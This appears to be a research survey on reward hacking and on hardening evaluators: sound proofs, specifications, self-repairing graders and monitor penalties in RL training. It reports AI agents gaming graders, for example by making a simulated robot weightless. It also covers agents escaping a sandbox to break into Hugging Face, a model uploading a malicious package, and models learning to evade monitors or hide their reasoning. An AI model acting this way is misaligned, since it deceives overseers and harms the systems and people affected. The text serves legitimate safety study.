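The network block did little because most exploits in this collection were local, so the figure may not apply to tasks whose answers are online. Separate grading was by far the most useful mechanism, but none of the six mechanisms helped with failure handling or meaning, because both depend on how the evaluator interprets a result and isolation only controls access.

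Failure handling is usually an ordinary programming problem. A developer can make the scoring code treat every crash or missing score as a failure without knowing much about the task. There is no similarly general fix for the semantic condition. In the billing task, the copied answers were correct, in the right format and in the right file, so even a perfect comparison with the reference would have accepted them. Blocking the network would have stopped that download, but a model that had memorised the answers in training could still submit them.

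In another case, the agent had to write a program that made a simulated robot walk, run and jump. When the grader ran the program, the program edited the robot's description to make the robot almost weightless, so almost any movement passed the physics checks. The agent itself had written only to files it was allowed to change, so the structural checks found no violation. A model that read the program and its earlier versions detected the manipulation. In one revision, the agent had repaired only the code that located the robot's description.

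Isolation also depends on the software that provides it. One agent found that the service managing its container accepted commands without a password, and used that service to write to a protected results folder. The service was part of the testing infrastructure and was not in the task's files, so an audit of the task could not have found the weakness. The grader rejected the agent's file, but other benchmarks on the same infrastructure would have had the same weakness.

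In a much more serious failure in July 2026, agents running mainly on an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for a benchmark's solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answers they needed, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

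### Proof checkers as evaluators

A proof checker is the strongest evaluator available for tasks that people can state formally. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Because software can check the proof, nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that language models suit this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

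This removes the usual danger of searching through many candidates. In the hacked-share formula, $f$ is the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer. If the checker is sound and a correct answer means a valid proof of the stated theorem, then $f = 0$, and the hacked share is zero however hard the problem is and however many proofs the model tries.

The length of the proof does not matter either. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, has 17.4 million lines. No person has read it, but six checkers have accepted it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

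The guarantee requires a sound checker that the submission cannot change. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug. A second, independent checker reduces the risk from such bugs. The other danger is that the submission can change the checker, as in the Terminal-Bench case, where the agent's file switched off a check that might have worked perfectly.

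Developers can prevent some of this by keeping the theorem separate from the proof. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a template for AI-written proofs in which one folder contains only the trusted theorem statements. Two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, check the submitted proofs against those statements. As in the boundary argument, the model writes the proof but does not control the statement it has to prove.

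### Proving the right statement

A valid proof can still be useless if it proves the wrong thing. Suppose the sorting programmer from the start replaces her tests with a formal *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. If it requires only that the output be in ascending order for every input, the program that returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of this. She can strengthen it:

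$$\text{For every list } x,\ f(x) \text{ is in ascending order and has exactly the same items as } x.$$

This specification excludes the empty list for any non-empty input, the row of zeros, and the program that stores the test answers. No finite set of tests could exclude all three. But the specification doesn't limit running time. A program that tries every possible order also satisfies it, and a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orders. A programmer who wants a fast program has to add that requirement.

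Mathematical statements can go wrong in the same way. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the variables to be zero. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so the mistake would eventually become obvious. A mistake that makes the statement true but easier than intended is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof with no sign of the error. A system that writes both the statement and the proof could raise its success rate by weakening the statement.

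In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, OpenAI claims in one paper to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result, so this was not deception, but it shows why "checked in Lean" is incomplete without the name of the theorem checked. A few days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

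Comparing the two can be quick when the statement uses familiar definitions from Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed library, but it takes much longer when the definitions are new. A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of code contain the definitions needed to understand the statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked all of the important ones. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because many errors would have made the theorem false. That reasoning works for a famous theorem with a precise known answer, but not for a new software task, where a mistaken specification may be easy to satisfy.

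### Cheaper proofs and the cost of specifications

Formal verification of software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

The proofs cover 239 *entry points*, the places where a test passes data into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each program must finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to inputs under 64 MB on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, so it may not apply to a real machine that differs from the model in a relevant way.

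The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications, so it did not have to write a new one by hand for each library. The fuzz tests look for crashes on a sample of inputs, and the proofs extend the same requirement to every input up to the size limit. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

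This worked on so many libraries because almost every program should avoid crashing. But not crashing is very weak evidence that a program does its job, since a function that always returns an empty list never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly points out that *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

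Claude also proved a stronger result about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression format. OpenNET reports that the proof shows the code follows the format's published standard. Engineers had already agreed on that standard, but a request to fix a bug or improve a website rarely comes with one, so someone has to decide what counts as correct before a proof can help.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the Anthropic project is consistent with it. The project's main specifications took little effort to write because they required the same basic safety property everywhere.

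Models can write specifications too. ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 experiment with CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programming, in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. CLEVER's automatic scoring also accepted 81.3%. This suggests that models may soon routinely translate clear descriptions into formal language. But the scoring depends on existing reference specifications, so it cannot show whether a model would notice a requirement missing from both the description and the reference, such as the need for a scheduler to handle every transaction.

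## Can an evaluator be corrected while a model is optimising against it?

A developer who cannot write a complete specification in advance may still be able to correct the evaluator as its gaps appear. Some gaps appear only once a search is under way, because the search changes which candidates the evaluator has to score. An evaluator that was accurate at the start can therefore become inaccurate even though nobody has changed it.

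Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, illustrate this with green fluorescent protein, whose brightness earlier researchers had measured in many variants. They trained a lightweight model to predict brightness from variants close to the natural protein, froze it, and used its predictions to guide a search for brighter variants. As the search moved away from the training data, it selected for the model's mistakes, so the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

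### Updating a cheap evaluator with real results

Janus is a search system for tasks where a trustworthy evaluation is slow. For example, testing a fast-charging schedule on a physical battery takes about four days, so a search cannot test every candidate. Janus uses quicker evaluators to choose which candidates to test, and revises these evaluators as results arrive.

A language model writes each low-compute evaluator as a short program, which can include equations and conditions from the subject, such as the point at which traffic exceeds a network's capacity and data starts to be lost. Janus then fits the program's adjustable numbers to the real results so far. This helps when results are scarce. In a preliminary test with only 12 network simulations, such a program located the start of congestion with an average error of 0.5 steps, compared with 2.1 steps for the best conventional statistical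 model.

Janus favours evaluators that put the best known candidates at the top of their rankings. This matters more than average accuracy, because only the top candidates get a real test. Janus also groups candidates by the similarity of their code and tracks how well each evaluator does in each group. The credit of evaluator $e$ in group $r$ is

$$F_{e,r} = (1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{meta}}(e) + \alpha\, g_{e,r}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}.$$

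Here $F_{\text{meta}}$ measures how well the evaluator ranks the stored results, and $g$ measures how well its recommendations in this group turned out. Of those recommendations, $n$ have had a real test, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly $g$ gains weight as $n$ grows. If $\kappa$ is 10, the two measures have equal weight after ten tests. An evaluator that keeps recommending bad candidates in one group therefore loses influence there, even if it still does well elsewhere.

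To limit the damage from the remaining errors, Janus follows a simpler rule and builds new candidates only from those that a real evaluation has confirmed are valid. A wrong prediction can still waste a test, but it can't fill the population with bad programs, which happened in the protein example. Janus also tests some candidates without ranking them first, in case all of its predictive evaluators score the same good idea too low.

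Liu and colleagues tested Janus on five simulated design tasks, including battery charging and the control of a chemical reactor, but not on proteins. On average, Janus needed 59% fewer real evaluations than a search that relied on them alone to reach 99% of that search's final improvement. The reduction ranged from 17% to 83%, with three runs per task. When the researchers turned off the evaluator updates on two of the tasks, the final improvement was 13% smaller on one and 34% smaller on the other.

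However, Janus treats the slow evaluator as correct. In these experiments that evaluator was a simulator, so a search that exploited a fault in it would have looked like a success.

### Accepting a patch only on outside evidence

A system that can edit its own evaluator can easily raise its score by weakening the checks. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a model edit its evaluator under strict conditions. Their system, HASE, trains one small model, Qwen3-8B, both to solve a task and to edit some of the software around it. On some tasks, the software it can edit includes the local evaluator that supplies its reward. The model cannot edit a second, outside evaluator, whose scores the researchers trust.

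Training in HASE runs in phases. During a phase, an edit to the local evaluator affects only the attempt in which the model made it. At the end of the phase, HASE sends selected solutions to the outside evaluator and lists those on which the two evaluators disagree. A patch becomes permanent only if it resolves more of these disagreements, keeps the evaluator's required interface and still gives the right verdict on a set of earlier cases. The model is rewarded in proportion to the disagreements its patch resolves. It therefore gets no reward for making the local evaluator more lenient unless the outside evaluator's verdicts show that the local one was too strict.

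In one experiment, the model had to pack circles into a square. The original local evaluator didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stuck out of the square. The model exploited this and scored 35.46 on it, but 0 on the outside evaluator. HASE accepted a patch that added both checks, and both evaluators then scored the model's solution at 2.607.

A later solution again scored well locally and got 0 from the outside evaluator. The patch had allowed circles to overlap by up to $10^{-8}$, to leave room for rounding errors, but the task allowed only $10^{-12}$. After a second patch corrected the tolerance, the evaluators' scores agreed from then on, and the model reached 2.635983, which matches AlphaEvolve's result.

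The first patch already had the wrong tolerance, but no solution on the list depended on it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can agree with every known case and still be wrong. Their printed code appears to contain another example. The final checker looks for circles that cross the edge or overlap, and accepts the packing if it finds none. In Python, any such comparison with the value "not a number" is false, so a circle with that value as its radius would pass every test. The earlier version would have rejected that circle because it required each circle to be inside the square. Unless other code catches this case, the patch that fixed the tolerance also introduced a new loophole.

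Another experiment suggests that the model needs to keep training after a repair. The task was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. The original evaluator accepted points outside the triangle, and HASE added the missing check. A model with frozen weights then reached a score of 0.0219, while one that kept training reached 0.0361.

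An exact checker for either of these tasks is a short program, so a developer could use it directly as the reward. A method like HASE would be more useful when the outside check is slow or scarce, such as a leaderboard that accepts a few submissions a week. The experiments do not show how well the repairs would work with so few disagreements to learn from.

### Small patches from contrasting examples

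When two evaluators disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which check is missing. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) identifies the missing check by comparing a good result with a bad one that the evaluator accepted.

For tasks in which an agent changes files or databases, VeriEvolve writes an evaluator using only the task's instructions and starting state. It revises the evaluator only between searches for better ways to do the task, so that scores within a search are comparable. On 30 file-handling tasks from the MCPMark benchmark, the evaluators agreed with the benchmark's own verifier on all 141 test cases that VeriEvolve had generated and on 113 of 122 distinct results that agents produced later.

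The evaluators accepted the final results of a weaker agent, GLM-5.2, on 21 tasks, but the benchmark's verifier rejected three of them. One of the three tasks was to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in every empty folder, but the evaluator checked only five of the eight. VeriEvolve compared the accepted result with a correct one from Claude and built pairs of test cases that differed only in the missing items. A new evaluator had to distinguish the two cases in each pair, accept Claude's result and keep all earlier verdicts. Adding three lines to the evaluator was enough to meet these requirements.

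Another task required a bug fix, but the evaluator did not check that the fixed code was present. When Li and colleagues asked a model to rewrite the evaluator without help, it failed in all four attempts. When they gave it a contrasting pair and allowed only a small, local change, it succeeded within two or three. The result comes from one task, and because the researchers changed both the information and the size of the edit, it does not show which mattered. Both could plausibly help, because the pair shows what the evaluator failed to check and a small edit leaves working checks alone.

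VeriEvolve repaired all three evaluators. The repairs used less than 1% of the tokens spent at this stage, and almost all the rest went to searching again under the new evaluators. The weaker agent then solved the folder task but still failed the other two, so a better evaluator did not always produce a better agent.

The benchmark's verifier had to identify the three errors before any of this could start. Li and colleagues checked whether disagreement between the two agents could have replaced the verifier. Flagging every accepted result that differed from Claude's would have caught all three errors, but it would also have flagged 10 of the 18 correct results. Many differences are harmless, and a system that treated each one as an error would make its evaluators too restrictive.

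### Giving the search less to exploit

Developers can also design a search so that it needs fewer corrections. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three evolutionary search systems on ten problems in computer systems research. They conclude that solutions are only as strong as their evaluators, and recommend robust checks and varied tests. In a cloud-scheduling problem, for example, they scored candidates on 30% of the recorded workloads during the search and reported the final results on the full set. A program that suits only the sampled workloads should lose some of its advantage on the full set. A separate set would be a stricter test, because the full set includes the sample.

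Cheng and colleagues also argue that correctness is often easy to check in this field, for example by confirming that a load balancer has scheduled every task. But someone still has to think of adding the check, and the evaluator that accepted a schedule with one transaction out of 100 lacked one.

Restricting what the search can edit and see also helps. Cheng and colleagues note that the code to be improved is often a short piece of a larger system, which makes the results easier for people to read and verify. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search whose agents can edit only a candidate program and a script for their own experiments. The script runs in a folder that contains neither the evaluator nor its hidden test cases. After submitting a program, the agent receives the program's score, or the type and location of an error, but not the program's printed output,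 which could reveal the hidden cases.

An agent can still learn under these restrictions, because it can generate its own test cases. Agents that could run experiments found better programs than otherwise identical agents that could not, on both the hidden cases and new ones. But the system enforces the restrictions through its own rules and has no operating-system sandbox, so they are weaker than the isolation of a separate grading container.

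In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used the search system OpenEvolve to look for *bijections*, rules that match each object in one set with exactly one object in another. A program can score well by listing both sets and matching them in order, but this doesn't help a mathematician understand how the sets are related. They therefore had a language model check for cheating and rate how simple and natural each rule was.

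When the same model rated the same program repeatedly, its scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Bad programs kept high scores when the ratings had little weight, and lucky ratings misled the search when they had a lot. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest using model judges to filter out cheating programs and scoring the rest with something more consistent. This makes sense because a search that keeps the highest score among many will tend to keep the luckiest rating. A filter only accepts or rejects, so a lucky verdict can't lift one accepted program above another.

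The researchers did not test this suggestion, and a cheat that gets past a filter keeps its full score. For example, one of their own programs received a near-perfect score for looking up a suitable match by trial and error, although the judge had instructions to reject cheating. A mathematician would have dismissed the program at once because it contained no rule.

### When a detector becomes part of the reward

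In training, the optimisation changes the model itself, and a common response to reward hacking is to penalise whatever a detector flags. Let $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ be the evaluator's score for an output $y$ on task $x$. Let $m(x,y)$ be 1 if the detector, or *monitor*, flags the output and 0 if it does not, and let $w$ be the penalty. The model then trains on

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) - w\,m(x,y).$$

This total is the new proxy metric, and the monitor is part of it. A model can avoid the penalty by doing the task honestly or by exploiting the evaluator in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and training favours whichever earns more reward.

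In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this question in three environments. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds. Neither the prompts nor earlier training encouraged the model to cheat.

| Environment | Task | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems | Replace the function that runs the tests |
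| Medical chat | Answer patients who suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time | Agree with the patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biography | Write a paragraph about a historical figure | Add many facts at the expense of accuracy |

Most of the experiments used the coding environment, where every run without a monitor ended in reward hacking. The researchers tried two kinds of monitor, a larger language model that judged the answers and a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They set both to flag about 5% of honest answers in tests before training.

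Most runs still ended in reward hacking, even with a penalty from either monitor. The model trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and the one trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did worse than a model trained in the same environment with the loophole removed.

The judge became less accurate as the model trained against it. In three runs that the researchers examined closely, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs, so a fresh judge brought in at the end would have missed many of the same hacks. One text feature associated with the judge's errors appeared in 5% of hacks from runs without a monitor and 29% of hacks from runs with the judge.

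### Why patterned errors matter more than the error rate

Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate, both at preventing hacking and at improving the model's honest performance.

The rewards help to explain this. The coding environment pays 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag costs 3 points. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking usually began. If the monitor makes random errors 10% of the time, the average rewards are

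$$\text{hack: } 0.5 + 3 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honest work gets a higher reward, and the model can't improve its odds of evading the monitor, because the monitor's errors don't depend on what the model writes.

Suppose instead that the monitor misses the same 10% of hacks, but they are all of one kind. A hack of that kind earns 3.5 points every time, and any other hack earns 0.5. Training makes the undetected kind more common until it accounts for nearly all hacks, so a monitor that used to catch 90% of hacks ends up catching almost none. Accuracy measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy later, because training changes the mix of hacks.

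The same arithmetic gives a rough limit for random errors. If honest attempts succeed with probability $s$ and the monitor errs with probability $\varepsilon$, a hack earns $0.5 + 3\varepsilon$ and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - 3\varepsilon$. Hacking pays better only if

$$\varepsilon > \tfrac{s}{2}.$$

With a 35% success rate, the limit is 17.5%. The artificial monitor with 70% accuracy exceeds this limit, so average rewards alone do not explain why it did no worse than the real monitors.

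According to the formula, easier problems should help because they raise $s$. When Wong and colleagues trained without a monitor, 60% of runs on an easier set of problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 100% on the usual set, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Without a monitor, a hack always gets a higher reward than an honest attempt, so something else must also contribute. The researchers suggest that frequent rewards for correct answers compete with the rewards for hacking.

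### Making a monitor harder to evade

Wong and colleagues compared four real monitors that had performed similarly before training, and the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly when its monitor was GLM 5.1 and 12.7% when it was Qwen3 235B. Letting the monitor reason before answering helped one of these two and hurt the other.

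Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking at all. Heavier penalties suppressed it more, but they also made satisfying the monitor a larger part of the model's training objective. With the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

A developer can instead discard flagged attempts, so that the model does not learn from them. To test this, the researchers compared the probe's scores on the trained and original models' activations for the same text. Under the ordinary penalty, the score fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model had learned to produce activations that received lower scores from the probe. Discarding flagged attempts caused no such fall. Some hacking continued because the probe had scored certain answers wrongly from the start.

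Training the probe on hacks from the same environment appeared to work even better. When the researchers trained it on hacks from three earlier runs and repeated those runs with the same seeds, there was no reward hacking and the probe's score did not fall. In runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its score fell by 0.32. A monitor can therefore be getting worse at detecting hacks even when the hacking rate is low.

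The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two environments, with more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or a probe that discarded flagged attempts. In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking by more than 22 percentage points, to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. These results come from one small model. The researchers also already knew about the loopholes, so they could check the true hacking rate when choosing settings, which a developer facing an unknown loophole could not do.

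Penalties carry a further risk for models that write out their reasoning, which Qwen3-4B did not do in these experiments. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for hacks that a monitor spotted in its reasoning could lead it to obscure that reasoning and keep hacking. Drori and colleagues (2026) found that the same may happen even when the monitor reads only the final output. A developer who uses such a penalty may therefore lose the evidence that would have revealed the remaining hacks.

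### Correcting training with some correctness labels

Moya and colleagues proved that a verifier's feedback alone cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. They also designed *projected audit correction*, which uses outside information. During training, an auditor checks some of the accepted answers and labels each one correct or wrong.

These labels show which change to the model's weights would make the audited errors rarer. Simply adding that change to training can do harm, because the same weights also produce correct answers, and these may become rarer too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the change that would affect how often the verifier accepts an answer. The weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

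$$\dot{\theta} = g - \lambda\, P_\perp \nabla p_A.$$

Here $g$ is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, $\nabla p_A$ is the direction that raises the probability of audited errors fastest, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. The projection $P_\perp$ removes any movement along $g$ from the correction, so the growth in acceptance is unchanged. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, any probability that the correction takes from errors must go to correct answers.

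The earlier example with three answers shows the difference. The model starts with a 20% chance of the correct answer, 30% of the accepted error and 50% of the rejected answer. With $\lambda = 3$ and every error audited, the three probabilities initially change at these rates:

| Training | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward alone | +0.032 | +0.063 | −0.095 |
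| With the correction, not projected | +0.054 | −0.148 | +0.094 |
| With the projected correction | +0.117 | −0.022 | −0.095 |

Without the projection, the correction removes errors quickly, but most of their probability goes to the rejected answer. Adding the projection slows the fall in errors but makes correct answers rise more than twice as fast.

The correction has to be strong enough to overcome the verifier's pull towards errors. If $p_H$ is the probability of an accepted error, errors become rarer when

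$$\lambda\,\lVert P_\perp \nabla p_H \rVert^2 > \nabla p_H \cdot g,$$

which in this example means $\lambda$ above about 2.2. The proof also assumes that the labels are right and that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce. Partial coverage can still work if the audited errors point the correction in roughly the right direction.

The proof also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If it rejects some, training may make those correct answers rarer, and total correctness can fall even as the verifier accepts fewer wrong answers. The guarantee holds for an exact, infinitely small step, whereas real training takes larger steps based on samples.

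Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task. After ordinary training, the verifier had accepted almost all of the model's answers on this task, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of answers to test prompts were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. In a simpler simulation, the correction without the projection at first reduced correct answers as well as errors, while the projected version increased correct answers.

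The small loss from auditing only a quarter is encouraging, but the task made auditing easy. Each prompt contained a wrong answer for the model to copy, so the errors the auditor saw probably resembled the ones it missed. The labels were also exact, because a program could work out the right digits. On a real coding task, an audit might need an engineer's time or a much slower set of tests. A model judge would be faster, but the model being trained could learn to exploit any pattern in the judge's mistakes.

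## Why are people still needed?

Audits during training and other fixes depend on people at some point, but part of the work is already automated.

### How much people still do

Zhong and colleagues call the standard response to exploits "manual and reactive". Maintainers discover an exploit, remove the offending submission and patch only the affected verifier. Zhong and colleagues were presenting an automated alternative, so they had a reason to stress the contrast, but the repairs to SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench mostly fit their description.

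Practice is also changing at Terminal-Bench. For version 2.0, an agent tried to cheat on each task, and people still reviewed its transcripts. The official repository later went further by adopting an early hacker-fixer loop. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, by the loop's developers, describes its role there as auditing, so the adoption is evidence that the search for loopholes is being automated, but not that repair is.

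Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company checks for unwanted behaviour in training. It started building tools for this with Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it had noticed only late. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every training environment, before and during training, but a person had to decide each flagged case. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were appearing faster than staff could fix them.

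Discovering a loophole late can waste days of training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

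In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software, owners tested and fixed their environments, and every fixed environment needed a new certification. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments. That figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks, so the share with exploitable loopholes is unknown. In late August, after the company's models had broken into real systems during security tests, some high-risk environments were still on hold awaiting manual review.

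OpenAI's practice is harder to judge. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and that the model's written reasoning turned slightly more often to how it would be graded or monitored as training went on. Neither fact shows how many environments OpenAI reviews or repairs, or whether people do that work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the activity if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. People make decisions there too, but about a running model rather than its evaluator. Anthropic's account is not evidence of how OpenAI or Google reviews and repairs its environments.

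At Anthropic, at least, software does much of the searching for loopholes, so the claim that people still patch them by hand needs refining. The bottleneck has been judging and fixing what the software finds.

### Deciding what counts as legitimate

The best-supported explanation is that someone has to decide which ways of passing a test are acceptable. KernelBench, the benchmark for fast GPU programs, has many borderline cases. One exploit in Zhong and colleagues' collection skips a redundant operation, such as finding the maximum of a single number. The program runs faster and its output is identical. Many engineers would call that good optimisation, but it defeats a benchmark meant to test whether a model can write the operation efficiently.

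Numerical precision raises the same problem. A program can run faster by calculating less precisely, and its result may still be within the allowed error. A few submissions with speedups between 10-fold and 12-fold had used lower precision in a way Zhong and colleagues considered arguably legitimate, so they counted an attack as successful only above 12-fold instead of 10-fold, a judgement that directly affected the attack success rate.

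Whether a solution is acceptable sometimes depends on why the person wanted the work done. In one task from the later hardening project, an agent had to fix a script so that it would run under dash, a simple command interpreter. The agent added a line that restarts the script under bash, a more capable one. The verifier passed the fix because the output and exit code were correct. This may be good enough if the owner only wanted the script to work on a machine that has both, but it fails completely if the owner wanted to stop depending on bash.

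The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a target level of performance as fast as possible. According to Li and colleagues, who built the HackBench test of monitors, METR saw agents freeze part of the model or stop training the moment they hit the target. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to tell these brittle gains from legitimate optimisation.

People can say what a task is for, but they sometimes misjudge whether an evaluator serves that purpose. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

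The same difficulty is greater in robotics, because evaluators often have to infer a robot's success from imperfect cameras and sensors. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) compared about 150 methods of checking robot behaviour by their cost, how early and how often they give a verdict, and how much a high score reveals about the task. Human verdicts came closest to the intended task but were expensive. Signals from the robot's own model, such as its uncertainty about an action, cost almost nothing but revealed more about the model than about the task.

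To reduce the human work per judgement, developers use human verdicts to train automated evaluators. In one method, a person watches a recording of a robot and draws a curve showing its progress from 0 to 1. A model learns from a small set of these curves and then scores a much larger collection of recordings. However, its scores may be inaccurate for behaviour unlike anything in its training data, and optimisation tends to produce such behaviour.

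### Exploits that automatic attackers miss

There is also direct evidence that an automatic attacker's ability limits what a hardening loop can repair. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues hid the verifier's source code from the attacker and turned off the sharing of repairs between tasks. The loop stopped after two rounds and labelled the verifier robust because its attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, found no more exploits. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of attacks without hints and 44% with them, the same rates as against the original verifier. When the loop's attacker could read the source code, the loop ran for eight rounds and both rates fell to zero.

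Human researchers also devised exploits that the loop handled poorly. All eight published exploits in the Terminal-Bench test came from people, and agents had not used them in the wild. One replaces bash with a program that records a passing score and exits before the tests run. It worked in 78% of attempts before hardening and 68% after. Zhong and colleagues say some human discoveries require creative leaps that agents currently miss.

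Creativity may be only part of the explanation, because these attacks all tampered with the software around the tests. The revised system stopped most documented attacks by grading in a separate container. The researchers made that design change, which the first loop had not reached by patching.

It's also unclear how much the missed exploits matter. Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker and a model of the same generation will tend to find the same exploits, so the model will probably miss any that the attacker misses. This argument is reasonable for training, where developers can update the attacker along with the model, but less reassuring for a public benchmark, which stronger models will attempt later.

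A developer who controls the software around an agent can also cheat by giving the agent the answers, as OpenBlock did on Terminal-Bench. No patch to the verifier can reliably prevent this. Zhong and colleagues treat it as a separate problem of designing rules and incentives, which leaves enforcement to a benchmark's maintainers.

Automated reviewers also miss things. In one of the security tests that went wrong, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Anthropic later found that its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, but that the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and this reasoning misled those monitors.

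Human planning had also failed, because nobody at Anthropic had tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The company's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff found that set while assembling transcripts for METR.

People could not have done the follow-up search alone. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. One person working full-time, spending two minutes on each, would need about 150 years to read those.

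### Tasks that leave no evidence

Some tasks cannot be verified from the evidence available, however good the attacker or the fixer. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which an agent must securely delete a file with shred, which overwrites the file several times before removing it. The ordinary command rm also removes the file, but without overwriting it, so someone with access to the disk might recover it.

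The test runs in a container that has no access to the underlying file system. From inside, the file is simply gone in both cases. Let $e$ be everything the verifier can observe and $V(e)$ its verdict. Since

$$e_{\text{shred}} = e_{\text{rm}}, \quad\text{it follows that}\quad V(e_{\text{shred}}) = V(e_{\text{rm}}).$$

When a real solution and an exploit look the same inside the container, the verifier must accept both or reject both. A person grading from the same container could not tell them apart either. The automated fixer could not rebuild the infrastructure underneath the container, so a person has to change what the test records, for example by giving the grader access to the disk, or drop the task.

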